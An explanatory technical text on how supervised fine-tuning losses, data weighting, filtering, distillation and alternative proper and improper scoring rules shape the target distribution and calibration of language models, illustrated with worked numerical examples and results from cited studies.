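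Repeating a training example has the same effect as giving it a higher weight. Mellum 2's training data included each dialogue about the model's name and origin three times. Early versions trained without such dialogues had identified themselves as an assistant from Google, although no Google model had produced any of the synthetic data. If the rest of the data contained one dialogue naming Google for every distinct dialogue naming Mellum, including each Mellum dialogue three times would raise the target probability of "Mellum" from 50 to 75 percent.

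Repeating the whole data set raises every weight by the same factor, so the number of epochs, or passes through the data, does not affect the target. But more epochs bring a model closer to the particular responses in its data. Two or three epochs are common in recent reports. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models, and *MIRA* both report two, while *Mellum2 Technical Report* and *Safety Mid-Training* report three. Chatterjee and colleagues used one epoch for 150,000 examples and five for the thousand-example data set.

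### Averages and response length

A long response has a larger summed loss than a short one because it contains more predictions. Some developers therefore average the loss within each response and then across responses, as *TriPhysBench* does. This weights each response by one over its length. Suppose half the demonstrators answer a prompt in 10 tokens and half in 40. Multiplying each frequency by its weight gives 0.5/10 = 0.05 and 0.5/40 = 0.0125, so the target gives the short answer 80 percent probability and the long one 20 percent.

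Suppose the first token determines whether an answer will be 10 or 40 tokens long. Summing the token losses gives the first token's loss a weight of 1 in both cases. Averaging them over the answer's length gives it a weight of 1/10 for the short answer and 1/40 for the long one. Training therefore puts four times as much weight on starting the short answer, even though demonstrators start both equally often.

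The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the intuition behind averaging within each response, which is that developers care about outcomes rather than individual tokens. The reinforcement learning guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that long responses dominate a batch when every token counts equally. Both discuss reinforcement learning, where the loss is not the log loss of a demonstration. In instruction tuning, long responses also contribute more to the gradient under equal token weights, but the target is still 50/50. Their extra tokens are separate predictions that the model has to learn in order to write the long answer.

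The conventional formula, as Chatterjee and colleagues write it, sums the losses of all responses and divides by the total number of response tokens in the data set. That total is constant, so dividing by it does not change which predictions minimize the loss. But training code usually divides by the number of response tokens in the current batch, which is smaller when the batch contains short responses. The table shows the resulting targets if 10-token and 40-token responses are equally common in the data.

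| What the program divides the summed loss by | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | 50% | 50% |
| Response tokens in a random batch of 64 responses | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Response tokens in a random batch of 2 responses | 68% | 32% |
| Response tokens in a batch where all responses have the same length | 80% | 20% |
| Tokens in each response | 80% | 20% |

With large random batches the shift is negligible. It returns in full if the program groups responses of similar length into the same batch to save computation. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) examines such batches for speech models and tests a loss that divides by a fixed number instead. It also cautions that AdamW, a common optimiser, rescales its steps, so the weights in the loss do not directly determine the sizes of the updates. The percentages are the targets of the average loss, and a particular run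 may not produce them.

Small batches can also arise by accident. A large batch often does not fit on one processor, so the program splits it into pieces. If it averages the loss within each piece and then averages the results, every piece counts equally, however many response tokens it has. With one response per piece, the target is again 80/20. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found this error in the training frameworks OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory and in early versions of verl. They trace it to code for pretraining, where each piece is full of text, so the token counts are equal.

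*Tulu 3* (2024) had found a similar problem in the widely used Transformers library and switched to a plain sum. Open-Instruct, the framework that *Fixing It in Post* (2025) used to compare data sets, also uses a sum by default.

Limozin and colleagues measured the error's effect by training a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to mathematics problems, three times for each setting. Correcting the averages raised its mean score on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 49.1, a gain of about one standard deviation between runs. A second bug made the optimiser use only the first piece of each batch, and correcting that bug alone raised the score from 48.3 to 53.4. The second bug does not change the training target, because dropping pieces at random gives no answer more weight than another. Benchmark scores are thus a poor guide to whether a bug has changed the target. These benchmarks also graded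 final answers, so a change in solution length need not affect the score.

### Filtering

Filtering gives a weight of 1 to the responses the developer keeps and 0 to the rest. The target is then the demonstrators' distribution over the responses that were kept.

Many developers filter training examples for correctness. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which trains models to carry out statistical tests, began with 4,611 analyses by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It kept the 3,851 that ran properly, reached the right decision about the hypothesis and met other conditions. For programming, *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) keeps only attempts whose final code passes all the tests.

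Suppose a demonstrator solves a problem in 2 of 16 attempts. After filtering for correct solutions, the target gives them a probability of 1 instead of 0.125. The developer wants this, but the target no longer reflects how often the demonstrator fails. If the demonstrator never solves a problem, filtering removes that problem from the data, so it has no target.

In forecasting, selecting cases by their outcome is a mistake. A model trained only on cases that ended in disaster will predict disaster, and an evaluation limited to extreme outcomes can favor a bad forecast. Lerch and colleagues simulated a quantity with a standard deviation of 1 and compared the best possible forecast with one that was always 2.5 too high. Over all cases, the average log losses were 1.22 and 5.90. Over the highest 5 percent of outcomes, they were 2.30 and 1.88, so the exaggerated forecast had the lower loss.

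Filtering by prompt avoids this. *GLM-5* (2026), for instance, kept only mathematical and scientific problems that were difficult for an earlier model. This changes which problems the new model is trained on, but not the target for any remaining problem.

For tasks with many steps, such as fixing a program, they also filtered within responses. If a demonstration contained a mistake and then a correction, they kept the mistake in the context but masked it from the loss. Suppose 30 percent of demonstrations run a wrong command at a given step and 70 percent run the right one. With the wrong command masked, the only target at that step is the right command. The steps after the wrong command still contribute to the loss, so the model also learns how to recover from it.

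*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models can end training far from such targets. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, and 22,222 of the 48,000 solutions were correct. Yu and colleagues trained some models on only the correct solutions and others on only the incorrect ones. A model that fully matched the incorrect solutions would get all its training problems wrong. But a 4-billion-parameter base model trained on incorrect solutions improved on those problems from about 13 percent correct to 34.6 percent, almost as much as with correct solutions (36.4 percent). Yu and colleagues propose that the models mainly learned to reason in organised steps, which the incorrect solutions also demonstrate.

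### Teacher models and label smoothing

When the demonstrator is itself a language model, developers speak of a teacher and a student, and of training the student as distillation. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the student can learn from all of them and not just from the token that the teacher happened to write. Write P(v) for the teacher's probability of token v at some position. The loss there is

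−Σ P(v) ln q(v)

This is the cross-entropy of the student's distribution under the teacher's, so its minimum is at q = P.

Training on text sampled from the teacher has the same target as training on the teacher's full distribution, because token v occurs with probability P(v) and adds −ln q(v) to the loss each time. Sampling is noisier. If the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2, the full distribution provides both numbers exactly, while the share of Canberra in 100 sampled answers would typically be off by about four percentage points. But sampling requires only the teacher's text, which is often all that a company sells access to, and it works even if the teacher and student divide text into different tokens.

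However, the student's target depends on the sampling settings. Developers often sample at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. The student's target is then this sharper distribution. If the developer also discards wrong answers, they are filtering samples from the sharper distribution.

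Label smoothing moves the target the other way, towards uncertainty. It replaces the loss for the token that occurred with a mixture of that loss, with a weight of 1 − ε, and the average loss over all V tokens in the vocabulary, with a weight of ε. Shao and colleagues show that, for any strictly proper rule, this moves the target from p(v) to

(1 − ε) p(v) + ε/V

With ε = 0.1, Canberra's share falls from 0.8 to 0.72 and Sydney's from 0.2 to 0.18. The remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. This discourages overconfidence at each position, but a model that matched this target would draw one token in ten at random from the vocabulary. The chance of generating 100 tokens without such a draw is about 1 in 38,000, so anyone who samples from the model has to exclude improbable tokens.

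A teacher can also provide next-token probabilities for text that it did not write. *Motif 3* trained a general model on demonstrations, derived seven specialised teachers from it, and then distilled their abilities back into the general model using text that the general model wrote itself. This method can provide targets for how to continue after the model's own mistakes, including those that no demonstrator made and that demonstrations therefore don't cover.

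## When a proper loss produces calibrated models

A strictly proper loss has its minimum at the true probabilities, which are calibrated. Training does not reach that minimum because the network can represent only some predictors, the sample is finite, and the number of training steps is limited. But calibration requires only that no simple adjustment of the model's predictions would lower its loss on new data by much. Base language models seem to meet this condition when they give short answers. They often fail to meet it when they reason at length or write long texts, and post-training often leaves models overconfident.

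### Calibration and refinement

Suppose half of all mornings are cloudy and half are clear. It rains after 90 percent of cloudy mornings and after 10 percent of clear ones. The table compares three forecasters.

| Forecaster | Forecast if cloudy | Forecast if clear | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Accurate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
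| Overconfident | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.084 | 0.325 | 0.409 |

To get the two middle columns, group the days by the forecast v and write c(v) for the fraction of those days on which it rains. Within a group, the forecaster states v while rain follows the probability c(v). As with any proper loss, the expected loss is then the entropy H(c(v)) plus the divergence D(c(v), v). Averaging over all groups gives

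expected loss = average of D(c(v), v) + average of H(c(v))

The first term, the calibration loss, is zero under a strictly proper rule exactly when c(v) = v for every forecast the forecaster uses, that is, when the forecaster is calibrated. The second term, the refinement loss, is low when the forecasts sort the days into groups in which rain is almost certain or almost impossible.

The constant forecast here is calibrated but uninformative, like the constant forecast of 0.3 in Brier's data. The overconfident forecaster is miscalibrated but has a much lower log loss. Minimizing log loss over a limited family of predictors can likewise select a miscalibrated predictor over a calibrated one.

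### A miscalibrated minimum

Logistic regression predicts one of two labels from a number x by computing a straight line, ax + b, and converting the result into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−ax − b)), which is the softmax for two outcomes. The user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, describes its logistic regression as well calibrated by default because it minimises the log loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) quotes this claim and gives a counterexample.

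In their example, the labels 0 and 1 are equally common. When the label is 0, x falls anywhere between −3 and 1 with equal chance. When the label is 1, x falls anywhere between −1 and 3. So label 1 has a true probability of 0 for x below −1, one half for x between −1 and 1, and 1 for x above 1. The log loss is lowest at a slope of about 1.45 with b = 0, which gives these predictions:

| x | True probability of label 1 | Prediction |
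|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

When the model predicts 0.79, label 1 occurs half the time, and when it predicts 0.83, label 1 always occurs. More data would not fix this, because the fitted curve already minimises the expected loss. The family does include a perfectly calibrated model, which has a = 0 and b = 0 and predicts 0.5 everywhere. But its log loss is 0.693, against 0.424 for the fitted curve, so minimising the loss does not select it.

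The true probabilities have a log loss of 0.347. The fitted curve gives every x its own prediction, so it separates the cases as well as the true probabilities do, and its refinement loss is also 0.347. The remaining 0.08 or so is calibration loss. Replacing predictions below 0.19 with 0, those above 0.81 with 1, and the rest with 0.5 would remove it without looking at x again.

### The local-optimality theorem

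An adjustment is a function κ that replaces every prediction v with κ(v), regardless of the input that produced v. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment lowers its expected loss.

The proof compares the losses separately for each prediction v. If the predictor is calibrated, the event occurs with frequency v in the cases where it predicts v. Since the loss is proper, no other report κ(v) has a lower expected loss in those cases, and averaging over all v preserves the inequality. If the predictor is not calibrated, setting κ(v) = c(v), the frequency with which the event occurs after a prediction of v, lowers the expected loss wherever c(v) differs from v, because the loss is strictly proper. Such cases have a positive probability, so the overall expected loss also falls. The total reduction is the calibration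 loss.

A model can be calibrated even when its predictions are far from the true probabilities. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases into groups called leaves and gives each leaf one probability. Adjusting the tree's predictions can only change these probabilities. If training has already given each leaf the probability that minimises the expected loss, no adjustment can reduce the loss, so even a crude tree is calibrated.

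Neural networks are not exactly calibrated, and nobody expects them to reproduce adjustments with arbitrary jumps. The main theorem of Błasiok and colleagues therefore allows only gradual adjustments, in which the change κ(v) − v differs between two predictions by at most the distance between them. For the Brier loss, let G be the largest reduction in expected loss from any gradual adjustment. Let S be the smooth calibration error, the largest value of

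average of (y − f) η(f)

where f is the prediction, y is the outcome coded as 0 or 1, and η is any function with values between −1 and 1 that varies as gradually as the adjustments do. If a coin is fair and a predictor always gives heads 0.6, then S is 0.1 and G is 0.01. The theorem states that for every predictor

S² ≤ G ≤ 2S

For the left side, let η be the function that attains S. We add either S η(v) or −S η(v) to every prediction v, using the sign that moves the predictions towards the outcomes (here the plus sign). Expanding the square shows that the Brier loss changes by −2S² + S² × (average of η²), so it falls by at least S². Clipping any prediction that leaves the range from 0 to 1 lowers the loss further. For the right side, a shift by η lowers the loss by 2 × (average of (y − f) η(f)) minus the average of η², which cannot exceed 2S.

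The log loss needs a change of scale. Suppose the true probabilities of an event are 0.1 and 0.9 in two equally common kinds of case, and a predictor states almost 0 and almost 1. Its smooth calibration error is only about 0.05, but its log loss can be as large as one likes, and so can the saving from an adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues therefore adjust the logit, ln(v/(1 − v)), by at most 4 in either direction. Write S′ for the calibration error with η as a function of the logit, at most a quarter as steep, and G′ for the largest saving in log loss. Then

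2S′² ≤ G′ ≤ 4S′

and S is never larger than S′. If no gradual adjustment of the logits lowers a model's log loss by more than 0.005, its smooth calibration error is therefore at most 0.05.

A deep network can carry out a gradual adjustment with a few extra layers, so if one would greatly reduce the loss, training would probably have made it already, or a developer would find it by making the network deeper. This argument can be proved in one idealised setting. Suppose training minimises the expected Brier loss plus λ times a measure of complexity, the family contains every adjusted version of each predictor, and adjusting a predictor raises its complexity by at most 1. Then no adjustment can reduce the expected Brier loss by more than λ, because training would otherwise have chosen the adjusted predictor, so S is at most √λ. Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance between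 ordinary training and this setting is a conjecture. Logistic regression clearly does not fit the setting, because bending its straight line produces a predictor outside the family.

### Training loss and test loss

The theorem is about test loss, the expected loss on new cases, but training lowers the loss on the examples in the data set. In a single pass through a very large data set, nearly every example is new to the model, so the two losses stay close. Błasiok and colleagues use the gap between them to explain why image classifiers from around 2017 were badly calibrated. Developers trained these classifiers on small data sets until the classifiers fitted every example, so a low training loss no longer implied a low test loss.

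Instruction tuning shares some of these features. Its data sets are small, developers usually train on them for more than one epoch, and a model can lower its training loss towards zero by memorising the response to each prompt.

Suppose demonstrators answer a certain kind of question in one of two ways, and 70 percent choose the first. A model that has memorised its training examples gives each recorded response a probability of 0.99, so its training loss is 0.01. On new questions of the same kind, it always gives the first answer a probability of 0.99. Its accuracy is 70 percent, the same as a perfect model's, because both pick the more common answer. A developer who monitors only accuracy would therefore miss the model's overconfidence, which raises its test loss to 1.39, compared with 0.61 for a model that gives the first answer a probability of 0.7.

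The theorem also suggests checking calibration by testing whether rescaling the logits lowers the loss. In this example, dividing them by 5.4 turns 0.99 into 0.70 and removes the whole excess. Practitioners call this temperature scaling, and they choose the divisor that minimises the log loss on held-out examples. A large fall in that loss means the model was miscalibrated. A small fall is weaker evidence of good calibration, because using a single divisor for all predictions is only one of many possible adjustments. It would do little for the logistic regression above, whose slope is already the best one.

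Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that language models avoided the miscalibration of those image classifiers because their developers watch the test loss and stop before it rises. Developers of classifiers watched the error rate instead, and often kept training while the test loss rose. This explanation is plausible for pretraining, but whether it holds for instruction tuning depends on how developers choose when to stop. Those who go by benchmark scores may well train past the lowest test loss. The paper compares finished models and does not track calibration after each pass over the data, so its results cannot show how much repeated passes harm calibration.

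### From tokens to meanings

Next-token calibration matters most when one token is the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice test. A model asked for the capital of Australia might write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or a full sentence, so no single token's probability measures its confidence that the answer is Canberra.

Nakkiran and colleagues sample many responses to a question and group those that give the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and the model counts as correct if that group's answer matches the reference answer. If 35 of 50 responses name Canberra, the confidence is 0.7. A calibrated model is correct on 70 percent of the questions where its confidence is 0.7. This confidence is calculated from the samples and is distinct from any confidence the model states in words.

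Their explanation of why such calibration might arise has three steps.

The first extends the local-optimality theorem to whole responses, and they prove it in full. Take all questions with a confidence of 0.7 and add a small number τ to the logit of every response in the largest class. Because the gradient of the log loss is the predicted probability minus the outcome, the expected loss on these questions changes at the rate

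τ × (0.7 − fraction of questions on which the largest class is correct)

If the fraction is 0.6, a negative τ lowers the loss. If it is 0.7, the rate is zero, and because the log loss is convex in the logits, no value of τ lowers the loss. The same holds at every confidence level, so a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

The second step assumes that, after pretraining, no adjustment the model could easily learn would reduce the loss by much. A 2024 theorem by Błasiok and other researchers lends this some support. It shows roughly that once the loss is minimised over one set of networks, adjustments that somewhat smaller networks can represent cannot reduce it further. The theorem does not establish that the usual training procedure finds this minimum.

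The last step asks which adjustments are easy for a model that writes one token at a time. To lower the probability of all Canberra answers, the model must change its first token, before it has written any answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjusted probability of each token is proportional to

(original probability) × (1 + (e^τ − 1) g)

where g is the chance that the response will end in the largest class if the model writes that token. Suppose the first token is "Canberra" with probability 0.5, "Sydney" with 0.1 and "The" with 0.4, and that half of the sentences starting with "The" go on to name Canberra. The overall confidence in Canberra is 0.7. Lowering it to 0.6 requires e^τ = 0.643. The factor is then 0.643 for "Canberra", 1 for "Sydney" and 0.821 for "The". After rescaling, the three probabilities are 0.429, 0.133 and 0.438, and repeating the procedure at later tokens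 brings the total for Canberra to exactly 0.6.

The formula needs little computation if the model can already predict g. We can only conjecture that such an adjustment is also easy to learn, but the conjecture leads to testable predictions. A base model should be calibrated when it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, even if it does not know which answer is right. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought) usually cannot predict its final answer in advance, so calibration may fail. The argument also gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or preference training, since neither minimises the log loss of responses.

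The theory assumes that the test questions and their answers resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because many people confidently write the wrong answer.

### Tests on question answering

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two mathematics data sets, GSM8K (school problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The SimpleQA questions were chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models. They took up to 10,000 questions from each data set, put five worked examples in each prompt and sampled 50 responses per question. The examples showed answers in the form of a word or phrase, a full sentence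 or, on the mathematics problems, a chain of thought. They extracted most of the mathematical answers with simple text rules and used another language model to extract and group the rest.

| Model | Word or sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

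Even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated on short answers, although they got fewer right. Among base models, calibration error on these answers showed no correlation with accuracy. Calibration and refinement can therefore vary separately in practice, because a smaller model's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

Base models are underconfident with chain of thought partly because of how the test counts answers. Suppose 60 percent of the sampled solutions to each problem reach the right answer and the wrong solutions are spread over many others. The most common answer is then almost always correct, but its share of the samples, which the test treats as the model's confidence, is only 0.6. The same base models were well calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics itself does not cause the underconfidence.

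Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models. The add-on predicted the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone, on GSM8K and for all three response styles. Models were well calibrated where the add-on predicted this distribution well and poorly calibrated where it did not, which was in the chain-of-thought cases and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This fits the theory, but the comparison has only 15 points from one model family and one data set, and chain of thought accounts for most of the contrast.

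The broad comparison of base and instruction-tuned models cannot show which stage of training worsened calibration, since most released models have gone through several. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version further trained with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. DPO also uses a log loss, but applies it to human comparisons, so it does not train the probabilities of responses to match their frequencies. The result suggests that instruction tuning with cross-entropy can largely preserve calibration, though it comes from one family of models and one training recipe.

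Xie and colleagues found the same ordering in a controlled experiment. They started from Qwen3-4B, which its developers had already trained with reinforcement learning, and continued training it on the same data with either supervised fine-tuning, DPO or GRPO (a common form of reinforcement learning). For classification, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Before this training, confidence tended to jump from near 0 to near 1 as accuracy rose. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on seven benchmarks from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable.

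Fine-tuning also helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 0.806 to 0.879. Rescaling confidence cannot do this because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

Xie and colleagues attribute the result to maximum likelihood, which makes a model match its data. The logistic regression above shows that this explanation is incomplete, since it too maximises the likelihood. The experiment is also favourable to fine-tuning, because the training data covered the same seven benchmarks and included questions about whether an answer was correct. It shows that cross-entropy can repair calibration on tasks for which developers supply suitable examples, but does not show that ordinary instruction data would do so for other tasks. (Reinforcement learning can also restore calibration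 if its rewards grade confidence.)

The choice of demonstrations also mattered. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on the original GSM8K solutions, its accuracy on that benchmark fell from 92.5 to 83.1 percent, but it rose to 94.6 percent when they used correct solutions the model had written itself. Low calibration error alone would therefore be a poor reason to choose a fine-tuning data set.

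### Entropy calibration in long texts

For an essay or a story there is usually no correct answer to compare with a confidence. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study another form of calibration, which Braverman and colleagues introduced in 2020. A model q is entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it writes equals its log loss on human text p:

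−Σ q(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln q(y)

The two sides are equal if q = p. If people write Canberra 80 percent of the time and Sydney 20 percent, a model that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an entropy of 0.611 and a log loss of 0.526. Its entropy is higher than its log loss, so its text is more random than its performance on human text warrants. Long texts become incoherent when entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

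The equality of log loss and entropy also follows from a kind of local optimality. A model can be adjusted by raising its probability for every complete text to the power a and rescaling the results to sum to one. At a = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the derivative of the log loss with respect to a is the log loss minus the entropy. If no such adjustment lowers the loss, this derivative is zero and the two are equal. But the rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts, which a model writing one token at a time cannot compute. By the reasoning of Nakkiran and colleagues, we would not expect training to find this adjustment, and the measurements are consistent with this.

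Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They prompted the models with the openings of Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems, using 5,000 examples per data set and generating up to 1,024 tokens for each. The log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly on human text, but the entropy per token rose steadily in the models' own text. Teacher forcing does not train a model to continue its own output, where one odd token makes the next harder to predict.

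Larger models were only slightly better calibrated on prose. Calibration error shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for articles and stories, and to the power −0.3 for code. Cao and colleagues calculate that at a power of −0.1, reducing the error tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data. To explain these rates, they propose a simple model in which a text derails whenever the language model writes a token that appeared only once in its training data, and the token of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. With m training tokens, the chance of derailing at each step then shrinks as m^(1/α − 1). The value of α was about 1.1 for the stories and 1.5 for the code, which gives powers of about −0.1 and −0.33. These are close to the measured values, but three data sets are too few to establish the relationship.

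Instruction-tuned models can write long, coherent texts because their entropy is lower. In the largest models that Cao and colleagues tested, entropy was too low, falling below the log loss, and the log loss on human text rose. Part of that rise is unsurprising, since instruction tuning replaces the distribution of human articles and stories with that of the demonstrators. Sampling at a lower temperature also reduced entropy and raised log loss. A higher log loss means that the model assigns less probability to some of what people write, so the gain in coherence comes with a loss of variety.

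Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure can, in principle, bring a model's entropy close to its log loss without raising the log loss. The procedure changes the probability of each possible next token according to how much entropy the rest of the text would have after it. The proof assumes that other models can predict this future entropy accurately. The procedure would need a separate predictor for every position in the text and every token in the vocabulary, each trained on repeatedly sampled continuations, so nobody could run it on a real language model.

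## Other losses for instruction tuning

Researchers have tried replacing the log loss in instruction tuning with other strictly proper losses and with improper ones. The Brier and spherical losses are strictly proper, so the demonstrators' distribution remains the target. The linear loss and similar losses are improper and shift the target, usually towards the most common answer. All of these losses have outperformed the log loss on some benchmarks, mostly when the base model already predicted the demonstrations well. However, benchmark scores do not measure whether a model's probabilities still match frequencies, and the main comparisons of these losses did not measure calibration.

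### Brier and spherical losses

Shao and colleagues first applied the Brier and spherical losses to each token in models trained from scratch to translate or to summarise news, changing only the loss. The log loss learned fastest and finished best on all three data sets, followed by the spherical loss and then the Brier loss. They suggest that the log loss did better because it has larger gradients early in training and because settings such as the learning rate came from earlier work that used it.

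The order reversed when they changed the loss late in training. They finished training a partly trained translation model with a different loss, keeping the total number of steps the same. The English-to-German BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 27.61 with the log loss, 28.01 with the Brier loss and 28.07 with the spherical loss.

The gains were often larger in instruction tuning. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned two LLaMA models on 52,000 demonstrations, again with the usual settings for the log loss, and obtained these BLEU scores:

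| Model and task | Log loss | Brier loss | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, English to German | 25.42 | 29.15 | 29.07 |
| LLaMA-7B, Chinese to English | 13.17 | 17.75 | 17.95 |
| LLaMA-13B, English to German | 29.35 | 29.54 | 29.82 |
| LLaMA-13B, Chinese to English | 16.27 | 19.99 | 19.59 |

On open-ended questions, the Brier and spherical models were better at reasoning and extracting information, while the log-loss model was better at writing and role-play.

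Properness probably does not explain these gains. The translation tests used beam search, which looks for a highly probable text instead of drawing one at random, so a model does well if it ranks a good translation first, whatever exact probability it assigns. An improper loss can train a model to do this too. Shao and colleagues also tested a loss from 2023 whose target is sharper than the data. On news summaries, training with it gave a score of 40.15 on an overlap measure, almost the same as the 40.20 with the Brier loss and higher than the 39.72 with the log loss.

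Shao and colleagues did not measure calibration, but they tracked all three scores on the English-German test set. Fine-tuning with the Brier or spherical loss improved the Brier score, the spherical score and BLEU, but made the log loss considerably worse. The three losses share a minimum, but a model that can't reach it will make some errors, and each loss weights those errors differently. The log loss penalizes a near-zero probability for a rare token much more heavily than the Brier loss does. The rise in log loss therefore doesn't show whether calibration got better or worse overall.

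The Brier loss belongs to a larger family of strictly proper losses. Up to a constant, they are

a Σ q(v)^(1+a) − (1 + a) q(y)^a

for any positive a, with the Brier loss at a = 1. Shao and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 1.5 and found that quality was best at 1 and fell noticeably above it. The sum over the vocabulary penalises concentrated distributions. Without it, a model could lower its expected loss by exaggerating the probability of the likeliest token.

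### The power family and its targets

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied losses that leave out this sum:

L(q, y) = (1 − q(y)^a) / a

As a approaches 0, this becomes the log loss, and at a = 1 it is the linear loss. All these losses are local, so by Bernardo's theorem the log loss is the only one that is strictly proper.

To find the target, suppose the next token follows the distribution p. The expected loss is

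(1 − Σ p(v) q(v)^a) / a

so minimising it means maximising Σ p(v) q(v)^a. For a between 0 and 1, this sum is concave in q, and it reaches its maximum where moving a little probability from one token to another gains nothing. The derivatives a p(v) q(v)^(a−1) must then all be equal, which gives

q(v) proportional to p(v)^(1/(1−a))

For a of 1 or more, q(v)^a is at most q(v), so the sum is at most Σ p(v) q(v), which cannot exceed the largest p(v). Putting all the probability on the likeliest token reaches that bound. (If two tokens tie for likeliest, the linear loss is equally low for any split between them, while a larger a favours putting everything on one of the two.)

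Suppose 60 percent of demonstrators continue with one token and 40 percent with another. The targets are:

| a | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (log loss) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 (linear loss) or more | 1 | 0 |

At a = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the target is the demonstrators' distribution with each probability squared and then rescaled. Sampling from a teacher at a temperature of 0.5 transforms the teacher's probabilities in the same way. In general, for a below 1, the target is the demonstrators' distribution at a temperature of 1 − a.

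The sharpening happens one token at a time, so the linear loss does not necessarily favour the most common response. Suppose 40 percent of demonstrators write just "Canberra." and 60 percent write a sentence starting with "The", but none of those sentences accounts for more than 24 percent of all responses. The target takes the most likely token at each step, so it starts with "The" and becomes a sentence that is much less common than "Canberra."

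### Strong and weak base models

Li and colleagues argue that the best loss depends on how well the base model already predicts the demonstrations. They fine-tuned models on worked mathematics solutions, medical reasoning, and puzzles that ask for a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. Before training, they measured the average probability that the base model gave to the tokens in the demonstrations. The table shows typical results for the Qwen2.5 family, with accuracy in percent.

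| Task and base model | Average probability before training | Log loss | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

The linear loss did better for all four models tested on mathematics. In medicine, scores under the two losses were always within two points of each other. On the puzzles, every model trained with the linear loss scored zero. Other tasks fit the pattern, with the linear loss doing better on programming, where the base model was already strong, and worse on questions in languages such as Yoruba and Telugu, where the base models were very weak.

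They explain the pattern by the gradients. For the whole power family, the derivative with respect to each softmax input is the log-loss derivative multiplied by q(y)^a. A token with probability 0.9 raises its own input by 0.09 per unit step under the linear loss and by 0.10 under the log loss. For a token with probability 0.01, the increases are 0.01 under the linear loss and 0.99 under the log loss. When the base model is strong, the tokens to which it assigns low probability are often slips or odd phrasings, and ignoring them helps. A weak base model assigns low probability to nearly all the tokens it needs to learn, so the linear loss teaches it almost nothing.

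In a further experiment that supports this, Li and colleagues kept the log loss but ignored every token with a probability below 0.2. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on mathematics from 22.67 to 38.16 percent, slightly higher than with the linear loss.

This thresholded loss has no single target distribution, because the result depends on where the model starts. With the 60/40 split above, a model that starts at 0.5 for each token learns from both and moves to 0.6 and 0.4. A model that starts at 0.85 and 0.15 never learns from the second token and moves towards 1 and 0. (Taken literally, the formula has an even lower loss if every token falls below the threshold, but the gradient does not register that jump.)

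Changes in the target may also explain part of the result. On mathematics, accuracy rose as a increased to about 1, then stayed level up to a = 10. The gradients differ greatly between a = 1 and a = 10, but the target is the same for every a from 1 upwards.

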